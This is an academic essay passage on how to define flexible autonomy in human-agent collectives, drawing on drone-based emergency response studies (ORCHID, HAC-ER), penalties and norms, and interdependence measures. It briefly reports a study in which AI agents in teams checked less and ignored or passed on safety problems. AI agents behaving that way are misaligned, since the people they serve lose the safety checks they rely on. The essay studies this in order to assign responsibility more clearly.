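Suppose a faulty sensor reports smoke where there is none, and a drone's software hands control to a responder as its rules require. The drone's autonomy has changed with context if context means what some member of the collective believes or detects, but not if it means the actual state of the world. Engineers need the first meaning to predict what the drone will do, and the second to judge whether the change was a good idea.

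### Context or a coordinator's authority

In Dybalova's studies, the rules took effect when a coordinator chose them, so it seems more natural to say that the players' autonomy depended on the coordinator's choices than to say it depended on the context.

Dybalova could reply that norms are part of the context in which people and agents make decisions. To a player, a new rule against blue tiles is a fact about the board, much like a wall. This is consistent, but it makes the definition too easy to satisfy. Every order changes the situation of the person who receives it, so a commander who gave and withdrew freedom at random would count as running a context-dependent system.

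A context-dependent definition would be better if it separated the reason for a change in autonomy from the authority to make it. If a fire chief takes over a drone because of smoke, the smoke is the reason and the chief has the authority. The drone's autonomy varies with context if the chief would not have taken over in clear air. To test this, researchers need to change one feature of the situation, such as the smoke, and see whether that changes who controls the drone.

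The drone experiment comes close to this test. With max-sum running, planners could take as much or as little control as they liked, and the experimenters varied whether half of the drones dropped out. Ramchurn and colleagues report that planners who changed a plan during a run usually did so because a drone had dropped out. But losing drones made little difference to the number of assignments planners made by hand, the simplest measure of how much control they took. Planners averaged 5.7 manual assignments without drop-outs and 4.9 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

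The planners still took the context into account. Some sent two drones to an important area so that if one failed, max-sum would pass its task to the other. They adapted to the risk of drop-outs in advance, without taking back control when one happened. A researcher who looked only for transfers of control would miss this adaptation.

AtomicORCHID also let people decide when headquarters should step in, whereas Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe designed transfer-of-control strategies to set the timing. Ramchurn and colleagues thought this worked well, but they admit it is unclear whether people who step in would do better to follow the agent's plan. They suggest that software should show people the likely effects of overruling it.

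The objection is therefore right that a definition of flexible autonomy must do more than name the context. Two human-agent collectives can face the same smoke conditions, for example, while only one has a fire chief who is allowed to take over.

### Whether a penalty reduces freedom

Dybalova's thesis has the Latin motto "ubi lex, ibi poena" (where there is a law, there is a penalty). An economist might say that her norms leave a member's freedom unchanged and only attach penalties to some options.

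The best reply is that penalties and freedom are connected. Suppose a drone can photograph a building from the street, which is worth 10 to its team, or from a roof, which is worth 14. Doing nothing is worth 0. A new norm prohibits photographing from the roof, and the table shows the effect of different penalties for breaking it.

| Penalty for using the roof | Value of the roof after the penalty | What the drone does | Options better than doing nothing |
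|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 14 | Uses the roof | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | Uses the roof | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | Uses the street | 2 |
| 20 | −6 | Uses the street | 1 |

The drone physically has two options whatever the penalty. A penalty of 2 changes only the team's score. A penalty of 6 changes what the drone does, although the roof is still worth using if something blocks the street. With a penalty of 20, the drone would take no pictures rather than use the roof, so the norm has much the same effect as a locked door.

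People complicate this, because a rule can affect them even if breaking it carries no penalty. To discourage responders from rejecting tasks, HAC-ER's designers made the phone show the task's deadline and a confirmation prompt when a responder tries to reject one. Every option is still available, and rejecting a task takes only one more tap, but the designers expected the prompt to change what people do. Many of Dybalova's participants likewise avoided breaking norms whatever the penalty.

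A penalty can therefore reduce freedom. A count of penalty-free options, which Dybalova's studies lacked, would be the same for people and software, and an observer could check it without knowing what anyone wants. But it would treat a fine of 2 and a fine of 20 alike, so it would be a poor guide to what software will do. To predict that, researchers would also need to report the size of the penalty and how the software weighs it.

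### The group and its members

Dybalova's norms can set the autonomy of the collective, of its members, or of both. The case of the four drones showed that one can increase while the other decreases. A critic could argue that a definition that allows both results doesn't describe a single concept.

Recent work on robots raises the same issue. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) describes a simulated search and rescue in which a language model directs flying and ground robots while fire spreads. The model can hand exploration over to a protocol, a shared procedure that determines which regions the robots visit next. The protocol then shares information among the robots and updates its plan without the language model.

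While the protocol runs, the team depends less on the language model. An individual robot isn't clearly more autonomous, because the protocol now determines where it goes. An engineer who reported that "autonomy increased" would need to say whether that meant the team or the robot.

A defender of the definition can reply that many ordinary properties also depend on whom they are applied to. A country can become more independent while its government restricts its citizens, and this doesn't make "independence" meaningless. Writers only need to specify whose autonomy they mean when they describe a collective.

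What is good for the members is still not necessarily good for the group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) found that groups in four simulated settings with shared resources had worse outcomes when each user had their own AI agent than when one agent served everyone. The study compared outcomes, so it doesn't show that the groups with separate agents had less autonomy. But it is a reason for designers to measure the group's results separately before giving every member more independence.

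### Who answers for the outcome

The context-based definition does not help establish who is responsible if, for example, somebody is hurt after a drone team and a commander have passed control back and forth all morning. Yet ORCHID named responsibility and accountability among the questions that its research on flexible autonomy should address. Jennings and colleagues also ask who or what will be responsible for a collective's results, and whether people will accept mistakes from agents that are still learning a job, but they leave both questions open.

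A defender of a context-dependent definition could fairly say that a definition of autonomy doesn't have to assign blame, just as a definition of speed doesn't have to state who pays for a crash. But a collective does need a record of who decided what, because control that shifts between people and agents is hard to trace afterwards.

HAC-ER kept such a record. The system combined reports from the public with drone pictures to find places that needed help, and planned the responders' work. ORCHID's researchers designed it with emergency responders and tested it with more than 100 users. Senior operators set tasks for the drones, but an operator nearer the scene could take over any drone, and everyone's screen then showed that a person was flying it.

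Ramchurn and colleagues had the system record which person or agent produced each piece of information and what that information was based on. Suppose an operator mistakenly marks a building as damaged, the planning agent sends responders there, and a commander approves the plan. If the operator later corrects the mistake, the system finds every decision that depended on it and alerts the commander. In pilot tests, commanders received these alerts in less than a minute.

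A record of decisions is useful evidence for an inquiry, but it doesn't show who was at fault. The commander approved a plan that rested on an operator's mistake, and the operator may have been misled by a report from the public. The record may also leave out inaction, such as when a commander could have taken over a drone but didn't.

Unclear responsibility can also cause harm. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification did.

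All the members in that study were software, so people might respond differently. But the study suggests that a collective should settle who is responsible at the moment control moves, instead of working it out from the records later. That requirement belongs in the rules for a particular collective. If the definition included it, a team with no clear lines of responsibility could not have flexible autonomy, even though such teams most need attention.

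### Describing interdependence instead

Some researchers think designers should stop asking how autonomous each member is. Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, reject the ideas that autonomy has a single dimension and that designers can add it to a machine like a component. Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, propose that designers start from interdependence, meaning the ways team members need or can use each other's actions and information. A dependency is required if a member can't do the job alone, and optional if help makes the job faster or safer. For each dependency, designers work out what members must be able to observe and predict about each other, and what they must be able to direct each other to do.

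AtomicORCHID is easy to describe in this way. Some rescues required both the medic and the firefighter. Their dependence on headquarters for warnings about the cloud was optional, because they had their own radiation readings, but valuable, because they couldn't see what was ahead. The agent's assignments were also optional, since players in the session without it carried out six rescues that nobody had told them to do. This description is more useful to a designer than a score for each player's autonomy because it shows, for instance, that headquarters should keep sending warnings even if an agent takes over all of the planning.

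Goodrich and colleagues add a way to measure the effects of one member on another. They look at all the ways a robot's work could unfold within a time limit, which they call its behaviour potential, BP. Its success potential, SP, contains only those that reach the goal. The share that succeed is the robot's fulfilment:

fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

Help from another member can increase a robot's success potential, but the helper may then achieve less because attention and computing power are limited. Suppose that, working alone, a drone would succeed in 60 of 100 equally likely situations and a responder in 80, for a total of 140. With the responder's help, the drone succeeds in 90. If helping lowers the responder's own successes to 65, the total rises to 155. If it lowers them to 40, the total falls to 130, and the pair would do better working separately.

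Goodrich and colleagues use this approach to compare levels of automation. In one of their illustrations, the robot performs best when it asks the person before acting, but the team performs best when the robot acts first and reports afterwards, because this takes less of the person's attention. A designer who considered only the robot's performance would choose the wrong level of automation for the team.

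They also ran 1,800 simulations of swarms with 50, 100 or 200 agents searching for a goal. In open space, a larger share of agents reached the goal in larger swarms, since more agents could find it and pass on its location. With obstacles, the effect reversed. At the higher obstacle density, about 20% of agents reached the goal in swarms of 50, but only a few percent did in swarms of 200. Goodrich and colleagues explain that obstacles split the swarm into groups that couldn't pass information to each other. However, they set the number of obstacles in proportion to the number of agents, so the larger swarms also faced more obstacles, and the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from crowding alone.

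One drawback of describing interdependence is the work involved. A team of eight has 28 pairs of members whose dependence a designer might need to consider, and a collective of 200 has 19,900. The members of most pairs will have nothing to do with each other, and designers could group members by role, but they would still have to revise the analysis as people and agents joined and left.

Dependence also doesn't determine authority. A medic and a firefighter on a rescue need each other just as much whether they volunteered or a commander ordered them to go. So a regulator can't use a list of what a person and a drone need from each other to determine whether the person can stop the drone.

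The proposal doesn't fully replace the idea of autonomy either. Goodrich and colleagues still rank robots by level of autonomy, but one robot ranks above another only if it can succeed in every way the other can and in more ways. A robot that accepts help therefore gains autonomy on their account, though it would lose autonomy on any account based on freedom from intervention. Their measure also needs a goal everyone agrees on, which is awkward in a collective whose members have their own interests.

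Interdependence is probably the better starting point for designing a team, because it directs attention to what members must be able to do for each other. It is less useful for recording who was allowed to decide what, and when that changed.

### What a usable definition would have to specify

The context-based definition identifies a subject for research, but two observers could apply it to the same event and disagree about whether anyone's autonomy had changed. To prevent that, it would need to be more specific about the change. A workable version might be that a member or group has flexible autonomy over a decision if someone or something with the authority to do so can change the options open to that member or group during the work, in response to stated conditions.

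Each part of this must be filled in for a particular case. The table fills them in for the moment in AtomicORCHID when headquarters sent players to a target that the agent had given up on.

| What to specify | In this case |
|---|---|
| Whose autonomy | The planning agent's |
| From whom | Headquarters |
| Over which decision | Where to send a pair of players |
| What counts as an open option | Any assignment that headquarters lets stand |
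| The condition | The players can run faster than the agent estimated |
| Who has to detect it | Headquarters |
| Who can make the change | Headquarters, without the agent's consent |
| Who can refuse | The players, by ignoring the message |
| When the change ends | When the agent next makes a plan, after a rescue |

Designers can easily overlook the last row. Because Dybalova's software couldn't lift a prohibition when its condition ended, a member's freedom could keep shrinking and never recover. A definition that required only some change during operation would count this autonomy as flexible. If a collective has to work for days, its designers should also specify how members regain their freedom.
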